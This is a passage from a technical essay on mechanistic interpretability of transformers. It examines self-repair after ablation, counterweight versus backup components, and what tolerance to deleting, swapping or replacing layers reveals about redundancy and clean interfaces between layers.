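Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss, even though no other component has behaved differently.

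Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of LayerNorm at around 30%, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as an upper limit on the average share of self-repair. They also cut off values below 0 and above 100% before averaging, and they advise readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the relevant tokens with resample ablation and on all of them when they replaced the head's output with zeros.

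Another part comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The helpful neurons differ between prompts, though. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

### Backups and counterweights

Those neurons mostly worked by subtracting less from the logit than before. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example. One component adds x to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x = 1, the two together contribute 0.3. If an experimenter removes the first component, the second subtracts nothing, and their total falls to 0. The logit drops by only 0.3 although the removed component had contributed 1, so by the formula above self-repair is 0.7.

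But the model in this example has no second source of the effect. The removed component had a net effect of 0.3, and all of it is gone. The later component is a counterweight, not a backup, so the example does not meet the definition of diffuse redundancy. Deleting only the later component would distinguish the two cases, because removing a counterweight would raise the total from 0.3 to 1, while removing a dormant backup would change nothing.

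In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair is the release of such counterweights. They asked four language models whether short statements were true or false, using pairs that differed in a single detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. They then adjusted those neurons in steps, where λ = 1 is the normal value, λ = −1 is the value for the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about the answer.

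A component that switched on only in an emergency would stay flat at first and then jump. Instead, the contributions of later components mostly followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant and γ is the strength of the component's response. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 had a negative slope, which made them counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and −½ fairly well. The response therefore seems to be in place before any ablation, which only reveals it.

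This is good evidence against a special emergency reaction, but it doesn't rule out spare capacity. A dormant backup can follow the same formula with own = 1 and γ = −1, contributing 0 when the main neurons work normally and 1 when their signal is gone. In each of the four models, the featured counterweight pushed against the correct verdict in the intact network and pushed towards it once the signal had been disturbed enough, so it did more than stop interfering. The study covers only one task and reads the answer from a single token. It also attributes at most 4.5% of the response to renormalisation, far below the figure from Rushing and Nanda, possibly because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with the opposite one need not.

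Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured several of these mechanisms side by side. They used the Mary and John task and split the loss as follows:

loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

Suppression comes from heads that normally lower the score of the right name, and the backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers. When the ten most important heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. The backup response contributed 0.51 of this and released suppression 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Both kinds of compensation can therefore operate in the same model at once.

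They also found that repair was weaker in larger models. In each of six Pythia models, they compared repair at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, ended about 0.05 above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion parameters, ended about 0.38 below it. One reason is that the largest model had much less suppression to release, 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smallest. A second model family, OPT, showed the same trend.

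Size alone does not determine how much a model repairs, since a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters repaired about 70% of the damage. That experiment ablated whole layers on factual prompts, while Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads on a task about names. Still, the results from Gupta and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a large model has the same redundancy as a small one.

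### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Language models also often give the right answer when their input has missing or misspelled words. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. They then corrupted between 10 and 90% of the numbers in new sequences. The 10-layer model still gave the right continuation half the time when 40% were corrupted. They also tested five existing language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on damaged questions and passages.

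To find where the recovery took place, they ran a model on a corrupted input and replaced some of its activations with those from the clean input. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, replacing activations at the corrupted positions had about 20 times the effect of replacing those at the clean positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed a similar shift. In the small models, removing four, six or all eight heads in one layer changed accuracy little on average, so recovery did not depend on any one layer's heads.

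Garg and Beck treat this as related to self-repair but distinct from it. If one number is missing from 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, the others still determine the rule. The spare information is in the input, so even a network with no spare parts could use it. Recovering from a damaged input therefore doesn't by itself show that a network could still work after losing a layer. The experiment with removed heads is closer to that question, but it only removed heads within a single layer of small models.

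Training can also change this kind of tolerance. After Garg and Beck trained the 10-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it answered correctly half the time even at 90% corruption, and it lost almost no accuracy on clean sequences.

### Redundancy does not imply a clean interface

Redundancy describes what happens to the output when a part is missing. A clean interface depends on whether a compact, checkable, sufficiently strong and independent contract exists at a boundary. Neither property implies the other, because all four combinations are possible:

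| | Clean interface | No clean interface |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerates the loss of a part | Three copies of a component with a majority vote | Two copies of a layer that writes an arbitrary code |
| Fails without the part | A translation step in a compiler | One copy of a layer that writes an arbitrary code |

A compiler turns the text of a program into instructions for a machine, and it does so in a series of steps called passes. Suppose that one pass rewrites every "for" loop as a "while" loop, and that the next pass can handle only "while" loops. The first pass has a clear contract: for any valid program, its output contains no "for" loops and behaves exactly like the original. Engineers can prove this and write each pass without knowing how the other works. But if someone deletes the first pass or swaps the two, the second pass receives loops that it cannot handle, and the compiler fails.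 (Some passes only make the program faster, and a compiler can do without those.)

The VGG network that Veit and colleagues tested also failed when they removed a layer. That result does not show whether the interfaces between its layers were well specified, since a compiler with well-specified interfaces between its passes would fail too if it lost one.

Triple modular redundancy, a standard technique in computer hardware, combines both properties. Three copies of a component receive the same input, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. Each copy has the same contract, and the voter's contract is that its output is correct whenever at least two of its inputs are. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail is

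3p² − 2p³

If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time. If each copy fails more than half the time, the vote fails more often than a single copy would. The voter has no backup unless the designers add one.

For the other two cases, suppose the early layer sends one of a million possible codes across a boundary. A coin toss for each code has decided whether the early layer may use it, and the late layer gives an acceptable output for exactly the allowed codes. In the notation of the previous section, R = W, so the only valid contract is the set of allowed codes. There are 2^1,000,000 such sets, and nearly all of them take about a million bits to describe. The late layer must contain that information too, because anyone could recover the set by trying every code. A contract therefore cannot be much shorter than the layer,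 and the boundary fails the compactness test.

With a single copy of the early layer, this network has neither property. If we add a second copy and a switch that passes on whichever output is available, the network can lose either copy without any change in its output, but R, W and the length of the shortest contract stay the same. Duplicating a part makes a network more tolerant without making its boundaries easier to describe.

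Real networks are surely less arbitrary than this one, and the argument does not establish whether the two properties tend to occur together in them. Perhaps some kinds of training encourage both. To find out, researchers would have to measure the two properties separately in many networks, because the result of deleting a layer does not show whether a network has contracts.

### Redundant parts can fail together

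The majority-vote formula assumes that the copies fail independently. This assumption is often reasonable when hardware wears out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that it does not necessarily hold for software, whose failures come from design mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

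The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from both universities shared them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson, who did not blame the specification, suggest that people tend to make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

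The experiment used short programs for a single task, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson do not claim that multiple versions are useless. They responded to criticism from supporters of the method in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program, now that language models have made them cheap to write.

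There is even less reason to expect independence from the layers of one network than from those 27 programs, because the layers learn together from the same data and to reduce the same error. They probably fail on some of the same inputs, although this is an inference from software and not a measured result about layers. In the max(a, b) example, both parts might output 0 on an unusual input where the right answer is 1. Deleting either part would not change the output, so the deletion would pass a test that compares the result with the intact network's, even though both results are wrong.

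### Whether redundant parts must share a format

One possible objection is that redundancy requires at least a shared format, because one part can stand in for another only if later layers can use the output of both. Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads in GPT-2 Small the residual stream that the name-moving heads normally read, the backup heads began to move names as well. On more general text, they sometimes do this without any intervention. Both groups of heads seem to respond to the same kind of signal.

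Rushing and Nanda connect this to the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many components refine a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. An early component may mark that a task needs doing, and the first head that can do it performs the task and marks it as done. If that head is missing, the original mark remains and a later head can perform the task. They describe the idea as speculative and mention evidence against it, including heads that do not seem to have backups.

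But redundancy does not always need a shared format. One part could write its result to the first entry of the residual stream and another to the second, on a different scale, and a later layer could compute the maximum of the first entry and ten times the second. Either part would be enough, even though only the later layer relates their encodings. LayerNorm can compensate for a removed component without any layer relating the encodings, because it enlarges whatever remains in the stream, however the other components have encoded it.

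Many of the measurements also concern only the model's last step. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the logit of some token, and every component that affects the output directly has to use the format that the model converts to logits. Two heads that both raise the logit of "Mary" therefore share that format, but they may have nothing else in common. Their agreement doesn't show what the vectors look like at a boundary in the middle of the network.

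When redundant parts do share a format, that format can help someone write a contract by indicating which directions in the residual stream to examine. In GPT-2 Small, a contract for the Mary and John task would still have to state that, for every sentence in a defined class, the main heads or their backups raise the right name's score by at least some minimum amount. The ablation experiments do not establish that minimum, because they measured averages over samples of prompts.

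## What tolerance to deleting and reordering layers shows

Deleting layers tests a different property from swapping them, and a network can tolerate one change while failing badly under the other. The formulas for two residual blocks show the difference exactly.

### Two blocks, with one missing or both swapped

Let block i come just before block j, and let x be the vector that enters block i. The intact network computes

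x + g_i(x) + g_j( x + g_i(x) )

Without block i, the result is x + g_j(x). The deletion has therefore taken away

g_i(x) + [ g_j( x + g_i(x) ) − g_j(x) ]

The first term is the update that block i no longer adds. The bracketed term is the change that update made to block j. Any later blocks also receive a changed vector.

If the two blocks trade places instead, both updates stay in the sum. Subtracting the swapped result from the intact one leaves

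[ g_j( x + g_i(x) ) − g_j(x) ] − [ g_i( x + g_j(x) ) − g_i(x) ]

Each bracket measures how much one block's update changes when the other block runs first. Swapping the blocks has no effect if the brackets are equal, such as when both are zero.

For small updates there is a simpler approximation, which uses the Jacobian. The Jacobian of g at x is a matrix with one entry for each pair of an output and an input, giving the rate at which that output changes with that input. For a function of one number it is just the slope. Multiplying the Jacobian by a small change in the input gives roughly the change in the output, so the effect of the swap is approximately

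J_j g_i − J_i g_j

with everything evaluated at x. Here J is the Jacobian of the update g alone, without the connection that carries x around it. *Residual Alignment* (2024), a study of image networks, uses the same convention.

*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) derives this formula for the attention and MLP parts of a transformer, with every update multiplied by a common scale τ. Reversing the order changes the result by an amount proportional to τ², plus smaller terms, while removing an update changes it by an amount proportional to τ. Halving every update would therefore roughly halve the damage from deletion and quarter the damage from swapping. In a network whose blocks make small updates, swaps should do less damage than deletions, whatever the blocks compute.

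### Commuting blocks need not be redundant

Suppose g_i(x) = 0.1x and g_j(x) = 0.2x. Block i multiplies its input by 1.1 and block j by 1.2, so applying both gives 1.32x in either order.

| Change to the network | Result | Difference from the intact result |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange the blocks | 1.32x | 0 |
| Run both blocks on x and add both updates | 1.30x | 1.5% |
| Replace block j with a copy of block i | 1.21x | 8.3% |
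| Delete block i | 1.20x | 9.1% |
| Delete block j | 1.10x | 16.7% |

Reordering the blocks does not change the output, but deleting block j changes it by about 17%, and nothing in the network makes up for the missing block. Tolerance to reordering is therefore not a sign of redundancy.

Two blocks that commute may still not work in parallel. Running them in sequence differs from running them side by side by roughly J_j g_i, which *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* points out can be large even when J_j g_i − J_i g_j is zero.

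A transformer's final normalisation step would remove the error in this example, because the deletion changes only the length of the vector, but it would not correct a change of direction. If block i turns the vector by 10 degrees and block j turns it by 20 degrees in the same plane, the total is 30 degrees in either order, but only 10 degrees without block j.

### Weak coupling without a contract

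Swapping two blocks also does little harm when they are weakly coupled, meaning that neither block's update changes much if the other runs first. Both brackets are then close to zero. This can happen at a boundary with no usable contract.

For example, suppose the residual stream holds the input and two empty slots. Block i looks up the input in an arbitrary table and writes the resulting code into one slot. Block j does the same with a different table and the other slot. Neither block reads the slot that the other fills, so they commute exactly. Suppose also that the late layers give an acceptable output for exactly the pairs of codes that the two blocks can produce. Then, as in the earlier example of arbitrary codes, no valid contract at the boundary after the blocks can be compact. The network therefore fails the test for a clean interface, even though swapping the blocks doesn't change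 its output. It also stops working if either block is deleted.

Tolerance does give some information about a boundary, though. If the output is still acceptable after a deletion or a swap, the altered vector must belong to W, the set that the later layers handle acceptably. If that vector also lies outside R, the set that the intact network can produce, then the later layers accept more than they need to, and a short contract needs this extra room. But each run tests only the altered vector for one input, while a contract has to cover a whole region of acceptable vectors. This link between robustness and contracts is an inference from the definitions, and none of the experiments below was designed to test it.

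### Deleting one layer at a time

An early deletion test on a language model appears in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Belrose and colleagues deleted each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile, the model's training dataset. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

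Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) write in *Transformer Layers as Painters* that, to their knowledge, nobody had repeated the experiment of Veit and colleagues on transformers. But they cite 2021 work in which Bhojanapalli and colleagues had already removed layers from transformers that classify images.

Belrose and colleagues connect the result to iterative inference, the idea that each layer takes a small step towards a better prediction. For small updates, the loss at the end of the network is roughly

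final loss ≈ loss at x + Σ g_k · ∇_k

where ∇_k is the direction in which the loss rises fastest at block k, and the dot stands for the inner product. An update that points against ∇_k lowers the loss. In Pythia 6.9B, the updates did so at least 95% of the time at every layer. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions) that never exceeded 0.05 in size. That is still far more than chance, since random vectors with as many entries, about 8.4 million, would rarely reach even 0.001.

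In this approximation, deleting a layer removes one term from a sum of 32, and none of the terms needs to be large. The order of terms doesn't affect a sum, so the approximation also predicts some tolerance to reordering. But small updates would explain the deletion result even if every layer wrote in a direction that no other layer used. The test therefore supports an explanation based on many small contributions at least as well as the one Belrose and colleagues favour, which is that layers have similar representations. It provides no evidence about whether layers that share a format also follow a contract.

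Lad and colleagues later ran a larger test, deleting each layer and swapping each pair of adjacent layers in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. Their full study covers 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each change, they ran a million tokens from the Pile through the model and measured the KL divergence from the original output, the share of tokens on which the top prediction stayed the same, and the change in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

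The models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy on top predictions when layers were deleted or swapped, without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust. But deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, and the model then spread its probability over many tokens instead of settling on a single wrong one.

Lad and colleagues think the first layer extends the step that assigns each token its vector. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token's vector. Deleting the layer removes this processing and gives later layers vectors unlike those they were trained on.

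Suppose an output is acceptable if the top prediction is unchanged. If the 72 to 95% is the share of unchanged predictions, then the altered vector fell outside W for 5 to 28% of tokens. That is impressive for a model that has lost a layer, but it doesn't guarantee an acceptable output. Average loss can therefore be misleading. This study also included Pythia 6.9B, and perplexity can rise very little even when many predictions change.

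GPT-2 models were more robust than Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which probably increases redundancy, and because its layers are smaller. GPT-2 XL divides 1.5 billion parameters among 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B has about the same total in only 24 layers, so deleting one layer from GPT-2 XL removes roughly half as much of the model. The comparison can't separate the effect of dropout from that of layer size, and the layer-size explanation requires no redundancy beyond many layers each contributing a little.

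### Swapping neighbouring layers

In the middle of the models, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the operations commute, though they note that more experiments are needed. The comparison alone is weak evidence for anything specific to those layers, because the τ and τ² scaling predicts the same ranking for almost any blocks with small updates. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that in every pair Garcia tested, interchange did no more harm than replacement.

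There are more direct ways to measure whether blocks commute. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) applies two parts of a network to the same batch of vectors in both orders and computes the size of the difference:

‖ A(B(X)) − B(A(X)) ‖

This measures order sensitivity where it arises. KL divergence at the output also includes the effects of later layers, which might shrink the difference through self-repair or amplify it.

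An appendix by Lad and colleagues comes close to measuring the brackets in the swap formula separately. For GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, they compared what each attention layer and MLP wrote to the residual stream before and after a swap, using cosine similarity. Layers mostly kept writing similar updates in their new positions. So g_j(x) pointed in much the same direction as g_j(x + g_i(x)), which is what weak coupling looks like. (Cosine similarity ignores length, so the updates could still have grown or shrunk.)

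Lad and colleagues also compared each moved layer's update with that of the layer it displaced. In the first half of the network, when an MLP was moved one place earlier, its update resembled the displaced layer's update more than its own usual one. The two neighbours seem to perform some of the same computation, with whichever runs first doing more of it. In the second half, the MLPs' updates became nearly perpendicular to those of their neighbours and changed little when the layers were swapped, which Lad and colleagues interpret as specialisation.

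Those later MLPs are more like the two rotations than the spare pump, because they tolerate reordering even though each contributes something of its own. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, the attention layers produced increasingly similar updates, but in the second half of Pythia 1.4B, their updates became nearly perpendicular and the layers became more sensitive to position. A single explanation for tolerance to swaps is therefore unlikely to fit both models, or even both halves of one model.

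In Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was as catastrophic as disturbing the first, while GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Yet Belrose and colleagues had found that deleting the last layer of Pythia 6.9B barely raised perplexity. The formula allows a swap to do severe damage even where a deletion does little, because a block that responds steeply to its neighbour's update can make the brackets large even if that update is small.

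### Four stages and the case for ensembling

The pattern of fragile ends and a robust middle led Lad and colleagues to propose four stages of computation:

1. Detokenization combines tokens into larger units, such as a first and last name. Early attention layers concentrate more on the previous five tokens than later ones do.
2. Feature engineering builds up information about the text without yet making much progress towards a prediction.
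3. Prediction ensembling starts around the middle of the network, where neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common.
4. Residual sharpening removes leftover information near the end, where neurons that lower the probability of tokens outnumber those that raise it.

The version published in 2025, Lad, Lee and colleagues' *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage residual calibration.

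In another experiment on this stage, they ran each of five consecutive layers twice in a row, so that the sequence became 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and so on. Doing this in the second half of the network made predictions more confident, and doing it at about 80 to 90% of the depth also improved scores on some benchmarks.

Lad and colleagues favour redundancy as the explanation for robustness. They suggest that residual connections let training form many shallow subnetworks that work in parallel and jointly determine the output, so losing one does little harm. The neurons that raise the same tokens and the evidence of self-repair both fit this account.

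The nearly perpendicular MLP updates are compatible with a vote, because perpendicular updates can raise the same token's logit. Suppose that logit is the first entry of a vector. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet both raise it by 1. The similarity data are also compatible with specialised layers that have little to do with each other. Deleting single layers can't distinguish such layers from an ensemble, for the reason the max(a, b) example illustrated.

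The results don't exclude clean interfaces either. A network engineered so that its middle layers meet short contracts with wide margins would also tolerate single deletions and swaps. Lad and colleagues did not look for contracts, and robustness scores would be much the same with or without them. If the four stages are real, the transitions between them might be good places to look for contracts. But the stages blur into each other, several can occur in one layer, and individual tokens may follow different routes.

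### Rearranging the whole middle

Sun and colleagues disturbed many layers at once. Their main model was Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They confirmed the overall pattern on BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They tested Llama2 on five benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, word prediction, pronouns and arithmetic word problems. They rescaled the scores so that 0 matched random guessing and 1 matched the intact model, and took the median.

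They left the first and last few layers alone and changed the group of layers between them in several ways:

| Treatment of the middle layers | Effect |
|---|---|
| Replace all of them with copies of the central layer | Scores fall quickly to chance |
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them in parallel and average their outputs | Gradual decline, milder than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Milder than running them in parallel |
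| Run them in random order | Among the two mildest |
| Run them in parallel and repeat this three times | Among the two mildest |

Sun and colleagues compare the layers to a line of painters passing a canvas along. Each painter adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on without adding any. The painters all understand paintings in the same way, so they can change places without ruining the picture. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space but perform different functions, which they describe as "uniformity (but not redundancy)".

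The algebra also explains why reversing the layers does more damage than putting them in random order. To the same approximation as before, reordering blocks changes the result by a sum of terms J_j g_i − J_i g_j, one for each pair whose order has flipped. Reversing 16 layers flips all 120 pairs, while a random order flips half of them on average. Sun and colleagues give essentially the same explanation in words, and it requires only that the blocks be weakly coupled.

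Averaging has a side effect that complicates the parallel test. The average of M outputs of the form x + g_k(x) is

x + ( g_1(x) + … + g_M(x) ) / M

so each update counts only 1/M as much as in the original network. Repeating the step should restore the lost strength, and the best number of repeats would then grow in proportion to M. That is roughly what Sun and colleagues found. They had a different reason to try it, which was that some layers may contribute only after others have prepared the input, as a painter of wheels needs to see a car first. Both effects may be at work, but the damage from a single parallel pass can't all come from layers missing each other's results.

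The strongest evidence against a simple kind of redundancy is that replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did more harm than leaving them out. If the middle layers all did the same thing, the copies would have been harmless. Sun and colleagues found that the copies moved the vectors away from the space the later layers normally receive. This can happen if the copies keep adding similar updates. As a rough illustration, 16 updates of equal length add up to a vector 16 times as long as one update if they all point in the same direction, but only 4 times as long if they are at right angles to each other.

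This excludes duplication but not the other forms of redundancy. A pump and a roof tank can back each other up even though neither could be replaced by a copy of some third device. Testing whether the middle layers back each other up would require comparing the effects of removing them separately and together. Many small contributions would also produce the gradual decline seen when layers are skipped. "Uniformity (but not redundancy)" is therefore a fair summary of the results only if redundancy means that the layers compute the same function.

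When Sun and colleagues skipped the same proportion of layers in the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama2, performance declined similarly in all three. Mistral-7B also behaved much like Llama2-7B. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to layer reordering.

Briefly retraining some of the shortened models on science questions helped if fewer than 30% of the layers were missing and did harm if more were. The remaining layers could apparently adjust to a small gap, but the experiment only measured recovery on the same kind of task. It did not test whether the retrained layers still followed any convention the original layers had used.

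### A shared representation space

Of these studies, Sun and colleagues' comes closest to the idea of a common interface, with its claim that the middle layers share a representation space. They support the claim with cosine similarities between the vectors at different layers. By this measure, the 40 layers of Llama2-13B fell into four or five groups: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group and the last one or two. In Llama2-7B, the middle layers with similar vectors were also the safest to skip or swap, which Sun and colleagues regard as stronger evidence than similarity alone.

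But residual connections make neighbouring vectors similar almost automatically. Take a vector of length 10 and add 20 updates of length 1, each at right angles to everything before it. The result still has a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with the original vector, even though every layer has added something completely new. If updates are small compared with the residual stream, similarity will be high and skipping a layer will do little damage. Small updates could therefore explain both observations, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for a shared space than it first appears.

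Perhaps the best evidence on format comes from the tuned lens paper's main experiment. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a translator, a linear map plus a constant, to convert that layer's vector into a form the model's final step can decode. A translator trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. It worked less well the more the two layers' statistics differed, and those statistics drifted steadily with depth. This suggests that neighbouring layers share most of a format, but that the format changes gradually through the model rather than staying the same throughout.

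The translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. They did as well as translators made for Vicuna on one set of conversations, and were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text. This is evidence that the layers share a format partly independent of the exact weights, but not that they follow a contract.

### Tasks that depend on order

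Tolerance also varies with the task. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, performance dropped most on science questions and arithmetic word problems under nearly every rearrangement, including skipping layers, reversing them and running them in parallel. Performance on tests of common sense held up better. They suggest that reasoning relies on steps that build on each other within a single pass through the network.

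In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, Llama2-7B had to find the total price of three sets of clothes. With some middle layers run in parallel, it set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 instead of $49.50 and a final total of $192.50 instead of $243. A fluency score would barely have changed. In terms of the swap formula, coupling should be strong where a later layer needs an earlier layer's intermediate result, but this is a single example, and they did not measure coupling directly.

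Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, compared two kinds of logical rule in GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A typical question is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the model answers true, false or unknown. The models were only 27 to 45% accurate at first, so the researchers trained them on such questions until they reached 93 to 96%. They then disturbed the layers and measured the change in the right answer's logit, using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the disturbance.

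Chauhan and colleagues found that layers were harder to replace for conditional rules ("if Dave is nice, then he is happy") than for universal ones ("all blue things are nice"). They suggest that conditional rules may be harder for the models. The middle layers appeared to have distinct roles in GPT-2 and Gemma, whereas the layers in DeepSeek were more interchangeable. They call their interpretations speculative.

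Their "layer swap", however, overwrites the activations at the output of one layer with those from another, rather than exchanging the two layers. Since these activations are the residual stream, overwriting layer 8's output with layer 5's has the same effect as skipping layers 6, 7 and 8. Overwriting layer 5's output with layer 8's sends the stream through layers 6, 7 and 8 a second time. The method therefore tests skipping and repeating layers, often several at once. This may be partly why the middle layers of GPT-2 looked less exchangeable here than in the work of Lad and colleagues, although the extra training and the narrow task could also explain it.

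Another experiment replaced the activations at a single word with those from a different prompt, for example changing "happy" to "great" at the end of a rule. For conditional rules in GPT-2, the model followed the new word about 50% of the time when the change was made at the first layer and about 5% by layer 6. For universal rules, all three models followed the new word at least roughly 40% of the time at every layer, so later layers can still use information at that word's position deep into the network. This indicates where the information sits, but an effect that may occur only about 40% of the time does not establish a guaranteed interface between layers.

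Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the models process the two kinds of rule differently, and favour neither a common interface nor general redundancy. Their data support this conclusion more than they support any account of the layer boundaries. Each model used the same weights for both kinds of rule, so how well a layer tolerates disturbance depends on the input as well as the layer. A contract could account for this by limiting its assumption to universal rules, but someone would have to define the vectors such rules produce in terms of the activations at the boundary.

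## Where tolerance to layer changes breaks down

Whether a network tolerates a change to its layers depends on the kind of change, how many layers it affects and the task. Much of the recent evidence comes from pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller and faster.

### Replacement and interchange can disagree

Garcia ran replacement, which tests whether one layer can substitute for another, and interchange, which tests whether two layers commute, on the same language models. He scored both by KL divergence from the original output. Interchange gives one score per pair of layers, but replacement gives two, because copying layer 4 over layer 5 differs from copying layer 5 over layer 4. He kept the worse of the two.

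In GPT-2 Medium, the two tests agree for neighbouring layers, and the best pair scores about 0.036 on both. The replacement score is below 0.10 for 98 of the model's 276 pairs, with a dense cluster from layer 3 to layer 12 (counting from 0). Every pair that includes the first or last layer scores above 2.

Interchange and replacement give different results in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model with about 8 billion parameters. Of 102 pairs at most three positions apart, 18 stayed below 0.10 under interchange and none did under replacement. For layers 25 and 26, interchange gave 0.056 and replacement 0.334, so swapping these two layers is fairly safe, but at least one of them cannot replace the other. The difference was milder in Llama-3.1-8B. Interchange did less harm than replacement in all 31 neighbouring pairs, but replacement was also below 0.05 in 27 of them.

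Garcia then used each test to choose layers for deletion and measured the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. With three layers deleted, the results were:

| Basis for choosing the layers | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 10.2% (layers 15, 17, 20) | 40.3% (layers 24, 25, 26) |
| Replacement | 48.1% (layers 28, 31, 32) | 39.1% (layers 9, 10, 11) |
| Random choice | 17.2% (layers 10, 20, 25) | 40.4% (layers 14, 19, 22) |

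Most of the large gap in the Qwen result comes from replacement choosing layers badly, since the random set did far less damage than the set chosen by replacement. The 10.2% figure comes from a version of the interchange method that deleted only layers from a group between 15 and 21. When the deleted layers had to be further apart, the damage was 15.3%, not much less than from the random set.

The choices are also hard to reconcile with the paper's stated rule, which first deletes the layer with the lowest divergence from any partner. In Qwen3-8B, layers 25 and 26 had the lowest interchange score, and layers 15 and 17 had the lowest replacement score. Yet the first layer deleted was 17 under interchange and 32 under replacement. Deleting layer 17 first under replacement, which the rule allowed, would have raised perplexity by 2.5% instead of 11.2%. The paper is a single-author preprint, and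 the nearly fivefold difference needs an independent check.

In Llama, the two tests picked sets of three layers with none in common, and deleting either set did the same damage. Deleting a random set did as much damage, so neither test was better than chance with three deletions. With five, the damage was about 85% for both tests' sets and 142% for the random set.

The disagreement matters for the two readings because a clean interface is a claim about substitution, which interchange does not test. Replacement is a closer test, but a layer can fail it and still have a contract, as the compiler passes described earlier do. The high replacement scores in Qwen3-8B are therefore evidence that its layers are not interchangeable parts, but they don't show whether each boundary has its own contract.

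### A substitute should beat an empty slot

Passing the replacement test is also weak evidence unless inserting the copy works better than deleting the layer. Garcia gives the figures for this comparison in GPT-2 Medium's best pair. Replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 raised perplexity by 6.6%, while deleting layer 5 raised it by 5.1%. Replacing layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.5%, while deleting layer 4 raised it by 5.6%.

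So replacing a layer with a copy was no real improvement over removing it, even in the pair that tolerated replacement best. The low divergence seems to reflect how little the model depends on either layer, which fits an explanation based on many small contributions. Sun and colleagues similarly found that filling the middle of Llama2-7B with copies of one layer did more harm than skipping those layers.

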